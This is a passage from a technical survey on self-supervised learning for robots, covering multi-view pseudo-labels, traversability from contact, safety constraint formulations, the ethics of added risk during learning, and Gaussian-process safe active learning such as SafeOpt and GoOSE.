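*μ = Σₗ rₗ zₗ / Σₗ rₗ*, with *rₗ = 1/σₗ²*

where *zₗ* holds the class scores from view *l*. The class with the highest combined score becomes the label for every view. Suppose two distant views put "bicycle" ahead of "pedestrian" by 1 point, each with a variance of 4, and one close view puts "pedestrian" ahead by 2 points with a variance of 1. The weighted average puts "pedestrian" ahead by 1 point, although a majority vote would have chosen "bicycle". Training then draws mainly on views that disagree with the combined label, because the network has little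 to learn from the others.

Ma and colleagues trained two networks on driving images from Singapore and adapted them to Boston without human labels. Both started at 70% accuracy in Boston. Swin-T, a transformer, rose to 89.3%, close to the 92.1% it reached with human labels. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, rose only to 77.3%, compared with 87.8% with human labels. The best competing method without labels reached 76.3% with Swin-T and 75.6% with ResNet-50, so the new method had a large advantage only with Swin-T. Ma and colleagues suggest that Swin-T has more capacity to adapt but needs reliable labels to use it. When Swin-T started from 65%, a version of the method with equal weights and randomly chosen frames reduced its accuracy to 40.2%, while the full method still raised it to 89.3%. The main experiments used the datasets' own links between views of an object, and replacing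 these with an off-the-shelf tracker lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The mathematical argument for combining views assumes that the network's errors average out to zero. If the network misreads an object in the same way from every distance, more views only make the wrong label look more certain. This may have happened with trucks. ResNet-50 recognised only 23.3% of them before adaptation and 19.2% afterwards, though Swin-T improved from 24.4% to 35.6%. The method also can't label objects that the tracker never picks up.

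These views come from recorded drives, and nobody steered a vehicle to obtain them, so approaching the objects added no risk. A delivery robot that moved closer to a pedestrian to get a better label would reduce its safety margin.

### Labels that only contact can supply

Looking at soft ground, even up close, doesn't show whether it will support a wheel. Off-road roboticists call this property traversability. *RoadRunner* (2024), a study of off-road driving, notes that it depends on the ground's stiffness, friction and granularity as well as its shape, and on the robot and how it drives. Two patches of sand can look the same to a camera even if a wheel would sink into only one.

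The robot can find out by driving there, then label the images it took on the way with the result. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes labels of this kind that come from vertical acceleration and from mechanical sensors that measure how the ground responds. Other systems infer traversal costs from driving behaviour. *TravSUITE* (Triest and Shaban, 2026) does this without human annotation, using inverse reinforcement learning to work out what costs would explain the routes a driver took.

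*Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. The researchers used two robots, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Husky, to collect about 50,000 images on 11 kinds of terrain over four months. Their system, COTRATE, first trains a small network to compress short stretches of readings from the joints, motors and inertial sensors into 16 numbers that describe the ground. The researchers drive the robot on smooth asphalt for five minutes as a reference, and the system scores any other ground by how similar its 16 numbers are to those for asphalt.

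The system then links how the ground feels to how it looks. It uses the robot's recorded motion to find the pixels in earlier images that show where the robot later stepped or rolled, and labels them with the score. It gives the same label to other pixels with nearly identical visual features. A second network learns to predict the score from the image alone, so the planner can assess ground before the robot reaches it.

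Hindel and colleagues presented the terrains one after another, as a robot might meet them, and then planned routes through three test sites. They measured each route's effort, which is its length weighted by the motor current typical of each terrain. At one site, Spot's effort was 10.0 on the shortest route and 7.0 on COTRATE's. The best competing method's route took 7.1, a difference well within the spread between trials. At a second site, COTRATE averaged 3.3 and the best competitor 3.9, again with overlapping spreads. In these tests, COTRATE has a clear advantage over ignoring terrain but only a small one over other learning methods, at least for Spot.

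The choice of contact signal mattered more. At the second site, routes based on vibration labels took an effort of 6.5 and those based on traction labels took 6.2, about twice COTRATE's. Ground that causes more vibration doesn't always take more effort to cross. The order of learning also mattered. Without a small store of features from earlier terrains to rehearse, the overlap between predicted and true terrain scores fell from 32.5% to 8.0%, because learning each new terrain overwrote the earlier ones.

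The last test was in a forest. Husky rolled over low branches with little trouble, but Spot's legs got stuck. The two robots learned different scores for the same ground, and afterwards Husky took a shortcut through the trees while Spot went around on gravel. Each choice was right for that robot. However, Spot's label came from getting stuck, which a safe system is meant to prevent.

A robot gets no contact labels for ground it avoids, which biases the training data towards ground that proved passable. One earlier method trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, only on ground the vehicle had crossed successfully, and treated poor reproduction as a warning. The 2025 study *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* cautions that such a network can also reproduce impassable ground well, and so rate it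 as easy to cross.

### The safety conditions in these studies

In the drone studies, the explicit limit is flight time. The planner searches for the path *ψ* that gathers the most information *I(ψ)* while keeping its cost *C(ψ)* within the budget *B*. The aerial planners fly at a fixed height, 30 metres in the Potsdam experiments, where the simulation contains nothing to hit. The version with pseudo-labels also restricts candidate positions to the edge of mapped free space, which keeps the drone out of known obstacles. Ma and colleagues use recorded data, so they need no safety condition. Hindel and colleagues include changes in height in the route cost to avoid obstacles, but this affects where the robot drives after learning, and their method does not limit what ground it may try in order to learn.

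Li and colleagues note in their review that an informative viewpoint may be unsafe or impossible to reach, and they include safety among the things an evaluation should report. None of the learning experiments above reports it.

Research on navigation goes further than collision avoidance. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) plans routes using conditional value at risk, the average penalty across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose a gravel path always has a penalty of 10, while a grass slope has a penalty of 5 in 95% of crossings and 60 in the other 5%, when the robot gets stuck. The slope's average penalty is 7.75, so a planner that minimises the average takes the slope. Over the worst 10% of crossings, the slope's average rises to 32.5 while the gravel's stays at 10, so a planner that uses conditional value at risk takes the gravel. Fan and colleagues used the method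 on wheeled and legged robots in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. However, their planner assesses risk to reach a destination and does not aim to gather training data.

The two lines of work meet in research on planetary rovers, where there is good reason to combine them because nobody can free a rover that gets stuck in sand. *EVORA* (2023), a study of off-road driving under risk, cites one such paper, *Active traversability learning via risk-aware information gathering for planetary exploration rovers*.

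### Seeking and avoiding the unfamiliar

Rückin's drones fly towards areas of high uncertainty because the network has most to learn there. Sinha and colleagues advise a robot to avoid conditions for which it has little data, because its perception is least reliable in them. Both rules are sound, but they conflict on whether a robot should enter an unfamiliar street.

Weighing information against risk doesn't help if the planner estimates both from the same number. Suppose it scores a path by information minus *λ* times risk, and uses the module's uncertainty *u* for both. The score is then *(1 − λ)u*. The robot goes where the module is most uncertain if *λ* is below 1 and where it is least uncertain if *λ* is above 1, so no value of *λ* makes it learn cautiously. The planner needs separate estimates of what the robot could learn in a place and what could go wrong there. For example, a shape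 behind railings may be a person or a bin, and an image of it may be very informative, but the railings prevent the robot from hitting it. The module's uncertainty may be just as high for a dark patch on the pavement that could be a puddle or a hole, but the robot could drive into the hole.

This also explains why the drone studies could ignore the conflict. A drone's network has no part in keeping it in the air, so the drone flies just as safely when it mistakes a car for a shed. But the delivery robot relies on its module's distance estimates to avoid hitting people.

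Observing from a distance is meant to give the robot some of the drone's advantage. It can photograph a crowded bus stop from across the road and keep its usual margin, but the images show people at the wrong distances. With the 500-pixel focal length assumed earlier, a person 1.7 m tall is about 106 pixels high at 8 m and 850 pixels high at 1 m, where much of the body may lie outside the frame. Training on the distant images may do little to improve perception at close range. A robot parked at the edge of the pavement with its brakes on avoids part of this problem. People walk past within a metre or two, and it won't drive into them however wrong its estimates are, though they could still trip over it. Observing from a distance doesn't help with traversability, because the label requires contact.

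Approaching in small steps is a natural compromise for collecting contact labels. Suppose a robot's wheels slip by 10% at the edge of a sandy area, the robot can still reverse out at 40% slip, and slip never increases by more than 20 percentage points per metre. The robot can then safely advance 1.5 m before measuring again. If slip there has risen to 25%, the next step can be at most 0.75 m. This works when the danger builds up gradually and the robot can retreat, so it fails for a thin crust over a hole. It might not have helped Spot either, because its legs could get caught in the branches on a single step. The method also requires a limit on how quickly slip can increase, which is typically unknown on unfamiliar ground.

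An operator could instead let a sturdier robot take the risk and share what it learns. Hindel and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between two robots, Husky and Spot. At two of the three sites, Husky did about as well with a model trained on Spot's experience as with one trained on its own. In the forest, though, a model trained on Husky's experience would have led Spot to treat the ground as passable. Each robot's model needed further training on the other robot's forest data before it suited that robot. Sharing is safest where the robots react to the ground in the same way, but on new terrain the operator may not know in advance whether they do.

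The conflict also eases if learning and working happen at different times. This is true of the simulated drone missions, which are flown only to collect data, and of the supervised test robot used in offline retraining. An operator could use the module's uncertainty to choose which dark side streets that robot visits, and keep the rest of the fleet out of those streets until the update is ready.

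When a robot has to learn on the job unsupervised, risk is better treated as a limit than as a penalty in the objective. The drone planner would then look for the path with the largest *I(ψ)* such that *C(ψ) ≤ B* and, as a new condition, *R(ψ) ≤ ρ*, where *R* measures possible harm, for instance by its worst cases. The robot could not take a path that breaks this limit, however much it could learn there, but within the limit it would still go where the module is weakest. The battery determines the budget *B*, but *ρ* can't be derived from any measurement of the robot, so someone has to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable for the sake of the data.

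## What counts as unacceptable risk

The condition *R(ψ) ≤ ρ* has no definite meaning until someone decides what *R* measures. It could count collisions or close passes, and the limit could apply to one step, one round or one year. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of safety constraint, which differ mainly in whether they limit an average or a probability and whether they apply at each step or over a whole run. It also mentions, outside the comparison, a requirement that the robot can always get back to safety, but a robot can satisfy any of these constraints and still behave unacceptably.

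### Forbidden states

The simplest limit is that the robot must never enter any state in a set *U*, so *sₜ ∉ U* at every step *t*. For the delivery robot, *U* might contain every state in which the robot is moving and a pedestrian is less than half a metre away.

A robot can obey this limit and still drive at full speed towards an elderly man, stopping 0.8 m short of him. If he steps off the kerb in alarm and a cyclist hits him, the robot still has not entered a forbidden state. Its makers can add such cases to *U* once they have thought of them, but a long enough list stops the robot from working at all, just as a car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage" (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017, *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*).

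Sometimes the danger depends on how often a robot enters a state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) construct a small example in which a safe plan and an unsafe plan pass through the same state. Suppose that crossing a tram track has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trapping a wheel. One crossing per round may be acceptable, but forty crossings carry a risk of about 4%, so the track itself can't sensibly be labelled safe or forbidden.

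### A limit on the probability of violation

The next option allows violations but makes them rare:

*P(sₜ ∈ U for at least one t from 0 to H) ≤ ξ*

where *H* is the number of steps in a round and *ξ* might be 1%. This limit ignores how bad a violation is. If *U* contains every contact with a person, brushing against a coat counts the same as pushing a child into the road. Majumdar and Pavone show how badly this can go with two options. One costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A planner that looks only at the cost each option exceeds at most 30% of the time compares 2 with 1.99 and picks the second.

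The limit also doesn't account for how long a violation lasts. The control method in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) applies one fixed penalty when a run becomes unsafe, however long it stays unsafe. Once a robot with this kind of planner has bumped into someone, failing to keep its distance for the rest of the round adds no further penalty. The same paper notes that even the best policy may sometimes include intentional violations of the constraint. With *ξ* at 1%, the delivery robot could push through a bus queue on one round in 200 to make up time and use only half its allowance.

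### A limit on expected harm

A limit on expected total cost accounts for both severity and duration. It requires *E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d*, where *c* is the cost of each step and *aₜ* is the robot's action. However, many safe runs can offset a rare disaster. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25 per episode. A policy whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest has an average cost of 10, well within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

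They also tested five standard training algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average cost, so the results reflect poor training as much as the weakness of that limit. Only one combination of algorithm and task kept its average cost within the budget, at 19. Its worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 139, and it completed little of the task.

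The worst 10% can be limited directly with the conditional value at risk, which Fan and colleagues used for route planning. But when Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on a navigation task with dense hazards, all of them made the robot nearly useless before its worst episodes came within the budget. On some simulated running tasks, however, policies met the limit and still performed well. One explanation they suggest is that the hazards in navigation lie where the robot has to go. Hazards on a busy pavement also lie in the robot's way.

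An average over rounds also hides who is harmed. The ten bad episodes could all happen outside the same school.

### A way back

Moldovan and Abbeel start from the observation that most exploration methods assume the learner can recover from any mistake. A crashed helicopter cannot. They therefore require that if someone recalls the robot at time *T*, it can return to its home state *s₀* with probability at least *δ*:

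*P(the robot reaches s₀ from s_T) ≥ δ*

A single return plan has to achieve this across all the worlds the robot considers possible. Suppose the robot drops down a kerb into a courtyard with two exits, one of which leads to a ditch, and the robot doesn't know which. A way out exists in either case, but no plan works more than half the time, so entering the courtyard is unsafe for any *δ* above 0.5. Checking the requirement exactly is intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check.

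In a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Mars, exploration with no return requirement reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map by only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring at least a 98% chance of being able to return (*δ* = 0.98) raised the reduction to 7,680, so the limit helped the rover learn by keeping it from getting stuck. Loosening *δ* to 0.70 raised the reduction to 35,975. The rover could therefore gain most of the possible information only by accepting up to a 30% chance of not getting back.

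This limit is too weak on its own for a robot on a pavement, because the robot could knock someone over and still satisfy it by returning home. The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), combines the limit with forbidden states. The robot visits a state only if the algorithm's model classifies that state as safe and the robot can get there and back safely.

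For the delivery robot, returning to safety mostly means stopping. At full speed it needs about 1.7 m to stop, so if it is 1.2 m from a standing pedestrian at that speed, it hasn't yet entered a forbidden state but can no longer avoid one. Its makers also have to decide where stopping counts as safe, since a robot that stops on a tram track may cause an accident.

### Why the period matters

*Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, 2024) allows a measurement only where the model gives a probability of at least 0.977 that it is safe. This is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than two standard deviations above its mean. If steps are independent and each has this minimum probability, the chance that 100 of them are all safe is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. In engine calibration, one of the paper's applications,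 an unsafe measurement might mean an excessive temperature, and an engineer may tolerate a few of those. But a delivery robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds.

To limit the total risk, a designer can work backwards with the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. It states that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps:

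*P(at least one violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_H*

Keeping the total risk to 1% over 100 steps therefore requires a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per step. Over an hour at ten steps a second, the limit is about 3 in 10 million per step. The allowed risk can also be divided unequally among the steps. The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides it among the constraints, and the delivery robot could likewise allocate half of its 1% to the ten steps that take it past a bus stop.

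The bound holds however the violations depend on each other. If they are independent, it is only slightly stricter than necessary, because the exact allowance for 100 steps is 0.0001005 each. But it neglects correlation, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out, so it can be very cautious when violations occur together. If all 100 steps would fail for the same reason, as with the pedestrian in the dark coat, the total risk is no higher than the risk of a single step. If each step had a 0.977 chance of being safe, the chance of 100 safe steps would then be 97.7%, compared with 10% if the steps were independent.

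Longer periods need surprisingly little extra distance if errors follow a normal distribution. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, derive a safety margin from the union bound. For a single quantity such as distance, with random disturbances of standard deviation *σ*, the margin is

*m = σ √(2 ln(H/ξ))*

With *ξ* at 1%, this gives 4.3*σ* for 100 steps (ten seconds) and 5.5*σ* for 36,000 steps (an hour), so keeping the same total risk over the longer period takes a margin only 28% larger. However, when a perception module overlooks a dark coat, its error is far outside its usual scatter, and no multiple of *σ* covers such errors.

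Each training update also uses up some of the allowed risk. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that their training method keeps the policy near the safety limit with probability at least *1 − Kδ̄* over *K* updates, where *δ̄* is the chance of failure they allow for each update. If *δ̄* is 0.01, the guaranteed probability falls to zero after 100 updates. The expected number of violations also grows with the number of robots. A fleet that completes 1,000 rounds a day, with a 1% chance of a violation in each round, would average ten violations a day.

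### Points chosen for their information

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer warn that their figure of 0.977 applies to a point drawn at random. An acquisition function doesn't choose points at random, so the ones it chooses may be unsafe more often.

One reason is that a learner searching for information tends to go as close to the limit as it can. Most places on the robot's route may have a 0.9999 chance of being safe, but the module already performs well there. The informative places are more likely to be those that barely meet the limit, so the places the learner visits will typically have close to the minimum allowed chance of being safe.

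The other reason is that the stated probability may itself be wrong in exactly those places. Suppose the safety model gives a 0.977 probability of safety at each of 1,000 possible positions. The true probability is 0.995 at the 900 positions in good light and 0.815 at the 100 in dim light. The average is 0.977, so the model would look accurate in a test on random positions. But if the acquisition function picks the dim positions, about 18.5% of its choices will be unsafe, eight times the stated 2.3%.

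The effect measured in Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer's experiments was much smaller. Fewer than 5% of the points were unsafe with every acquisition function they tried, which is at most about twice the intended 2.3%. Gaussian-process methods that choose data under limits of this kind depend on how well the model's assumptions fit the system, and Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer note that a poor fit is a particular danger when there is little data. That danger applies to the first dusk rounds, when little data is available.

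### Extra risk now for a safer module later

An operator might accept all this and still argue for a looser limit while the robot learns, on the grounds that a better module will prevent more harm than the learning causes. The argument has five premises:

1. The robot will work at dusk whether or not its module improves, and its current errors put people at risk.
2. Data from close encounters at dusk would make the module safer, and the operator has no safer way to get them.
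3. Gathering the data adds a known amount of risk for a limited time.
4. The harm that the better module prevents is greater than the harm that gathering the data is expected to cause.
5. It is permissible to put some people at greater risk if this reduces the total expected harm.

Suppose a fleet injures one person per 1,000 evenings. Gathering the data doubles this rate for 50 evenings, which adds 0.05 expected injuries. If the new module trained on that data then halves the original rate for the next 1,000 evenings, it prevents 0.5. On these figures, not gathering the data causes more harm, and the injuries it fails to prevent matter as much as those caused by gathering it. Most societies accept a similar trade-off when they let learner drivers onto public roads.

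Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made a related case for driverless cars in 2017. In nearly all of the many futures they simulated, releasing cars that were only 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting for much safer ones. But those cars were already safer than the drivers they replaced, while the delivery robot's operator is asking for permission to make the robot more dangerous at first.

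The later benefit is also uncertain. If a failed update does no harm, the trade above breaks even when the update has a 10% chance of working. If a failed update instead raises the injury rate by as much as a good one would lower it, and nobody notices, the update needs a 55% chance. Whether the risk is justified depends heavily on whether the operator can detect a bad update and go back to the frozen model. It also depends on premise 3. If the chosen encounters are ten times as dangerous as the safety model predicts, gathering the data causes 0.5 expected injuries, which cancels the gain even if the update is certain to work.

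Premise 5 raises the question of consent. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had not agreed to take part in a test, and she could not benefit from whatever the company learned from it. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, before launching a driverless service. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot may cause. The deposit could compensate an injured person, but that person would still have had no say in whether to accept the risk.

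Asking every passer-by for permission is impossible, however, and a rule that required it would also forbid ordinary driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less demanding test, under which putting someone at risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Learner drivers do fairly well by this test, because most people who share the road with them have been learners or rely on people who were. Pedestrians who walk the same street every evening would gain something from a better module, but someone who passes once would gain almost nothing, even though the operator profits in both cases.

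The first two premises are probably the weakest. The operator can take the robots off the pavement at dusk, which removes their risk. Then the learning no longer prevents injuries that would otherwise happen, and its main benefit is evening deliveries. This objection is somewhat weaker if vans make those deliveries instead, because vans hit people too. Premise 2 fails whenever a supervised test robot, a parked robot or a few lidar units could supply the same data, as they probably could for dusk. Premise 2 is more plausible for a shift that nobody foresaw and that appears only in ordinary use.

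If all five premises hold, they support a temporary increase in risk that the operator can end early, but they don't determine how that risk should be distributed. A total of 0.05 expected injuries spread across a whole city puts far less risk on each person than the same total concentrated on the twenty people who wait at one bus stop every night. An operator who relies on the argument therefore needs to limit the added risk to any one person as well as the total, and the law may set a lower limit than either.

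## Learning where it is safe to gather data

A planner can respect the limit *R(ψ) ≤ ρ* only if it can work out the risk of a path before taking it. A delivery robot usually can't do this on a new street, because nobody has measured how its brakes, its camera and the local pavement behave together. It has to learn the safety constraint while obeying it. The best-developed way to do this is safe active learning with Gaussian processes. Much of this work comes from researchers at Bosch, who test engines and can damage them with a bad combination of settings.

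### A separate model for the danger

A Gaussian process gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation for an unknown function at every input. Its kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs *a* and *b* are correlated. A common choice is

*r = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²)*

where the length-scale *ℓ* determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose the model predicts means *μₐ* and *μ_b* with standard deviations *σₐ* and *σ_b*, and someone then measures the value *m* at *a* without error. The mean at *b* becomes *μ_b + r (σ_b/σₐ)(m − μₐ)*, and the standard deviation there becomes *σ_b √(1 − r²)*. The new standard deviation doesn't depend on *m*. A learner can therefore calculate in advance how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty, though not which way the prediction will move.

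Safe active learning fits two Gaussian processes to the same experiments. One, *f*, models the quantity that people want to learn. The other, *g*, models a safety value *z*, which the engineers define so that zero or more is safe. For a fuel pressure *p* with a permitted maximum *p_max*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018, corrected 2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, use

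*z = 1 − exp((p − p_max) / λ)*

If *p_max* is 18 MPa and *λ* is 2 MPa, *z* is 0.63 at 16 MPa and zero at 18 MPa. Because *z* falls before the pressure reaches *p_max*, the model can detect that the limit is near without a measurement above it.

The learner repeats these steps:

1. Fit *f* and *g* to all measurements so far, starting from a few that an expert knows to be safe.
2. Among the inputs *x* where *P(g(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α*, find the one at which *f* has the largest standard deviation.
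3. Measure both quantities at *x*, add the results to the data and return to step 1.

The entropy of a normal distribution rises with its standard deviation, so step 2 picks the safe input with the highest entropy. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues combined this criterion with a Gaussian-process classifier that separates safe from unsafe regions in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tried the method on the task of holding a pendulum upright.

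The two models also give a cautious learner the separate estimates of information and danger it needs, so it can seek data where *f* is uncertain but hold back where *g* is uncertain.

### Stopping clearance at two speeds

Suppose engineers want to find out how fast a robot can safely drive near people. They put a foam dummy in a closed yard and measure the stopping clearance, which is the distance between the robot and the dummy after the robot stops. This robot has better brakes than the one in the dusk example. Its planner triggers a stop 2.4 m from the dummy, and half a second later the brakes start to slow the robot by 2.5 m/s every second. The calculated clearance is 1.2 m at 1.5 m/s and 0.6 m at 2.0 m/s.

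The safety model uses these figures as its means. Its standard deviation is 0.3 m at 1.5 m/s and 0.5 m at 2.0 m/s, which is further from any speed the engineers have tried. They allow a speed only if the mean minus two standard deviations is at least zero. At 1.5 m/s this lower bound is 0.6 m, so the rule allows the speed. At 2.0 m/s it is −0.4 m, so the rule bars it. (This is the 0.977 threshold again. The model puts the probability of safety at 2.0 m/s at 0.885.)

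The engineers now run a test at 1.5 m/s and measure a clearance of 1.2 m, as predicted. If the correlation between the clearances at the two speeds is 0.87, the test halves the standard deviation at 2.0 m/s to 0.25 m. The lower bound there rises to 0.1 m, so the rule allows 2.0 m/s, although the robot has never driven that fast. The decision depends on the measured clearance as well as the reduced uncertainty. If the clearance had been 1.1 m, the mean at 2.0 m/s would have dropped to 0.46 m and the lower bound would have been −0.04 m, so the rule would still forbid that speed.

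The safe set grows when tests inside it raise the lower bound just outside it. It can grow only because the rule tolerates some risk. Zimmer and colleagues point out that a learner that required complete certainty would never leave the area where it started.

### From single settings to whole movements

An engine can't jump from one setting to another, and the pressure depends on recent settings as well as the present one. Zimmer and colleagues therefore choose one ramp at a time. A ramp is a straight path from the current setting to a new one, with five measurements along it. The models take both present and past settings as input. In step 2, the researchers now consider only ramps for which the probability that all five points are safe is above *1 − α*. From these, they pick the ramp whose five predictions have the largest joint uncertainty, measured by the determinant of their covariance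 matrix.

Setting *α = δ/N* keeps the chance of any unsafe ramp among *N* below *δ*, by the union bound. This guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct, which the proof does not establish.

No formula gives the joint probability for a ramp. The usual approach draws many random functions from the Gaussian process and counts how many cross the limit, which is slow when the allowed risk is small because crossings are so rare. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, found a shortcut. At each point on the path, they express the shortfall below the predicted safety value as a fraction of that value, so a shortfall of 1 means that the limit has been reached. If *m̃* is the median of the largest shortfall along the path, and *σ̃* is the greatest standard deviation of the shortfall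 at any point, then

*P(path unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m̃) / σ̃)*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m̃* = 0.4 and *σ̃* = 0.2, the bound is 0.13%. Estimating a median takes far fewer draws than counting events that happen once in 740 draws. In their tests the faster methods fitted in up to 6.5 times as many learning steps in the same time. The bound overstates the risk, so the learner rejects some safe paths, but the extra steps more than made up for that.

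Fitting the Gaussian process also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Decision-Making*, replace both the fitting and the search in step 2 with a neural network. They train the network beforehand on synthetic functions drawn from Gaussian processes with varied settings. In use, it proposes each new point directly, which is fast enough for real-time decisions. But the method no longer calculates the probability that the proposed point is safe, so the operator has to trust that the real system resembles the synthetic functions.

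### Tests on a fuel-injection system

Zimmer and colleagues applied their method to the high-pressure fuel injection of a combustion engine. The learner controlled an actuator and the engine speed, and had to keep the pressure from exceeding 18 MPa. It started with 25 ramps around a setting an expert had chosen, then planned 250 more. The planned ramps gave a more accurate model and covered the safe region faster than ramps drawn at random from those that met the same constraint. However, *α* was at least 0.5 in this comparison, so the rule allowed ramps with a 50% chance of exceeding the limit, as estimated by the safety model.

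Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer used a much stricter threshold, 0.977, on a formula that simulates the same system. Over 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, they compared entropy with their own acquisition function, which picks the measurement that most reduces the average uncertainty over all the sequences of settings the engine might go through. Their function was as accurate after 250 steps as entropy was after 1,000. They report that it was also safer, with 99.2% of points within the limit compared with 97.5% for entropy. That is about 8 violations per run instead of 25. One likely reason is that entropy tends to select points at the edge of the permitted region.

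Engine tests also have safeguards that back up the model. Zimmer and colleagues describe interrupting a ramp when the system detects excess pressure. *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments* (Schillinger, 2019), a thesis written at Bosch Engineering, includes an output limit that triggers an emergency shutdown. A robot's bumper can also detect a collision, but only after it has happened.

Engine calibration remains an active application. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) extends risk-aware search to cylinder pressure, where the safe boundary is unknown and the pressure varies between combustion cycles.

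### SafeOpt and GoOSE

An engineer tuning a controller needs to find the best setting, not model every setting accurately. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, looks for that setting without trying any that might be unsafe. It gives every setting a lower and an upper bound on its performance and tracks two groups of safe settings. Possible maximisers are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Possible expanders are those for which a good result would add a new setting to the safe set. SafeOpt next tries whichever member of the two groups has the widest gap between its bounds.

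In the original version, growth depends on a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast the safety value can change. If *l(x)* is the lower bound at a safe setting *x*, another setting *x′* is safe when

*l(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ 0*

Suppose the clearance falls by at most 1.5 m for each extra 1 m/s. If the lower bound on clearance is 0.6 m at 1.5 m/s, every speed up to 1.9 m/s is safe. If a test at 1.5 m/s then confirms a clearance of 1.2 m, the maximum safe speed rises to 2.3 m/s. As with wheel slip on sand, the limit on the rate of change must be known beforehand.

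The theorem assumes that the starting set is safe, that *L* is known, and that measurement noise is limited. It also assumes a known bound on the function's norm in the kernel's function space, which measures how large and rugged the function is. Under these assumptions, with probability at least *1 − δ*, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of steps, finds a setting almost as good as the best one reachable from the start through safe settings. A better setting may exist that can't be reached this way.

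This guarantee covers only the average result at a setting, which isn't enough for stopping distances. Suppose many tests show that the average clearance at some speed is 0.1 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m between single stops. The speed qualifies as safe because the average is above zero, but the robot would hit the dummy in 31% of stops. The engineers would have to define the safety value another way, for example as the clearance that 99.9% of stops exceed, which takes many more tests to estimate.

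SafeOpt also runs experiments in parts of the safe set that are irrelevant to the learner's task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta et al., 2019) presents GoOSE, an algorithm that can be added to any learner that ignores safety. When the learner suggests a decision, GoOSE accepts it if the lower bounds show that it is safe, and asks for another if even the optimistic bounds rule it out. Otherwise, GoOSE runs only those safe tests that could help determine whether the suggestion is safe. For example, a suggestion to collect images at 2.0 m/s would prompt the test at 1.5 m/s, while a suggestion to collect them at 1.0 m/s would prompt none. The guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's and rests on similar assumptions about smoothness and noise. This design is attractive for perception because the suggestions can come from any of the acquisition functions for images.

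### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to test SafeOpt on a real robot, a small Parrot drone. They adjusted two numbers in its position controller that set how strongly the drone responds to position error and to speed. Some of the 10,000 possible combinations were certain to cause a crash. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways and was scored on how well it did. It started with a stable but poor controller, and a setting counted as safe if its score stayed above a threshold close to that controller's score.

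A drone experiment dropped the Lipschitz constant and took all bounds directly from the Gaussian process, at two standard deviations. The first trials stayed close to the starting values, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the search in the best region. After 30 trials the drone had a fast, smooth response, and none of the settings it tried had performed below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with the most uncertain combination of settings, which makes the drone unstable.

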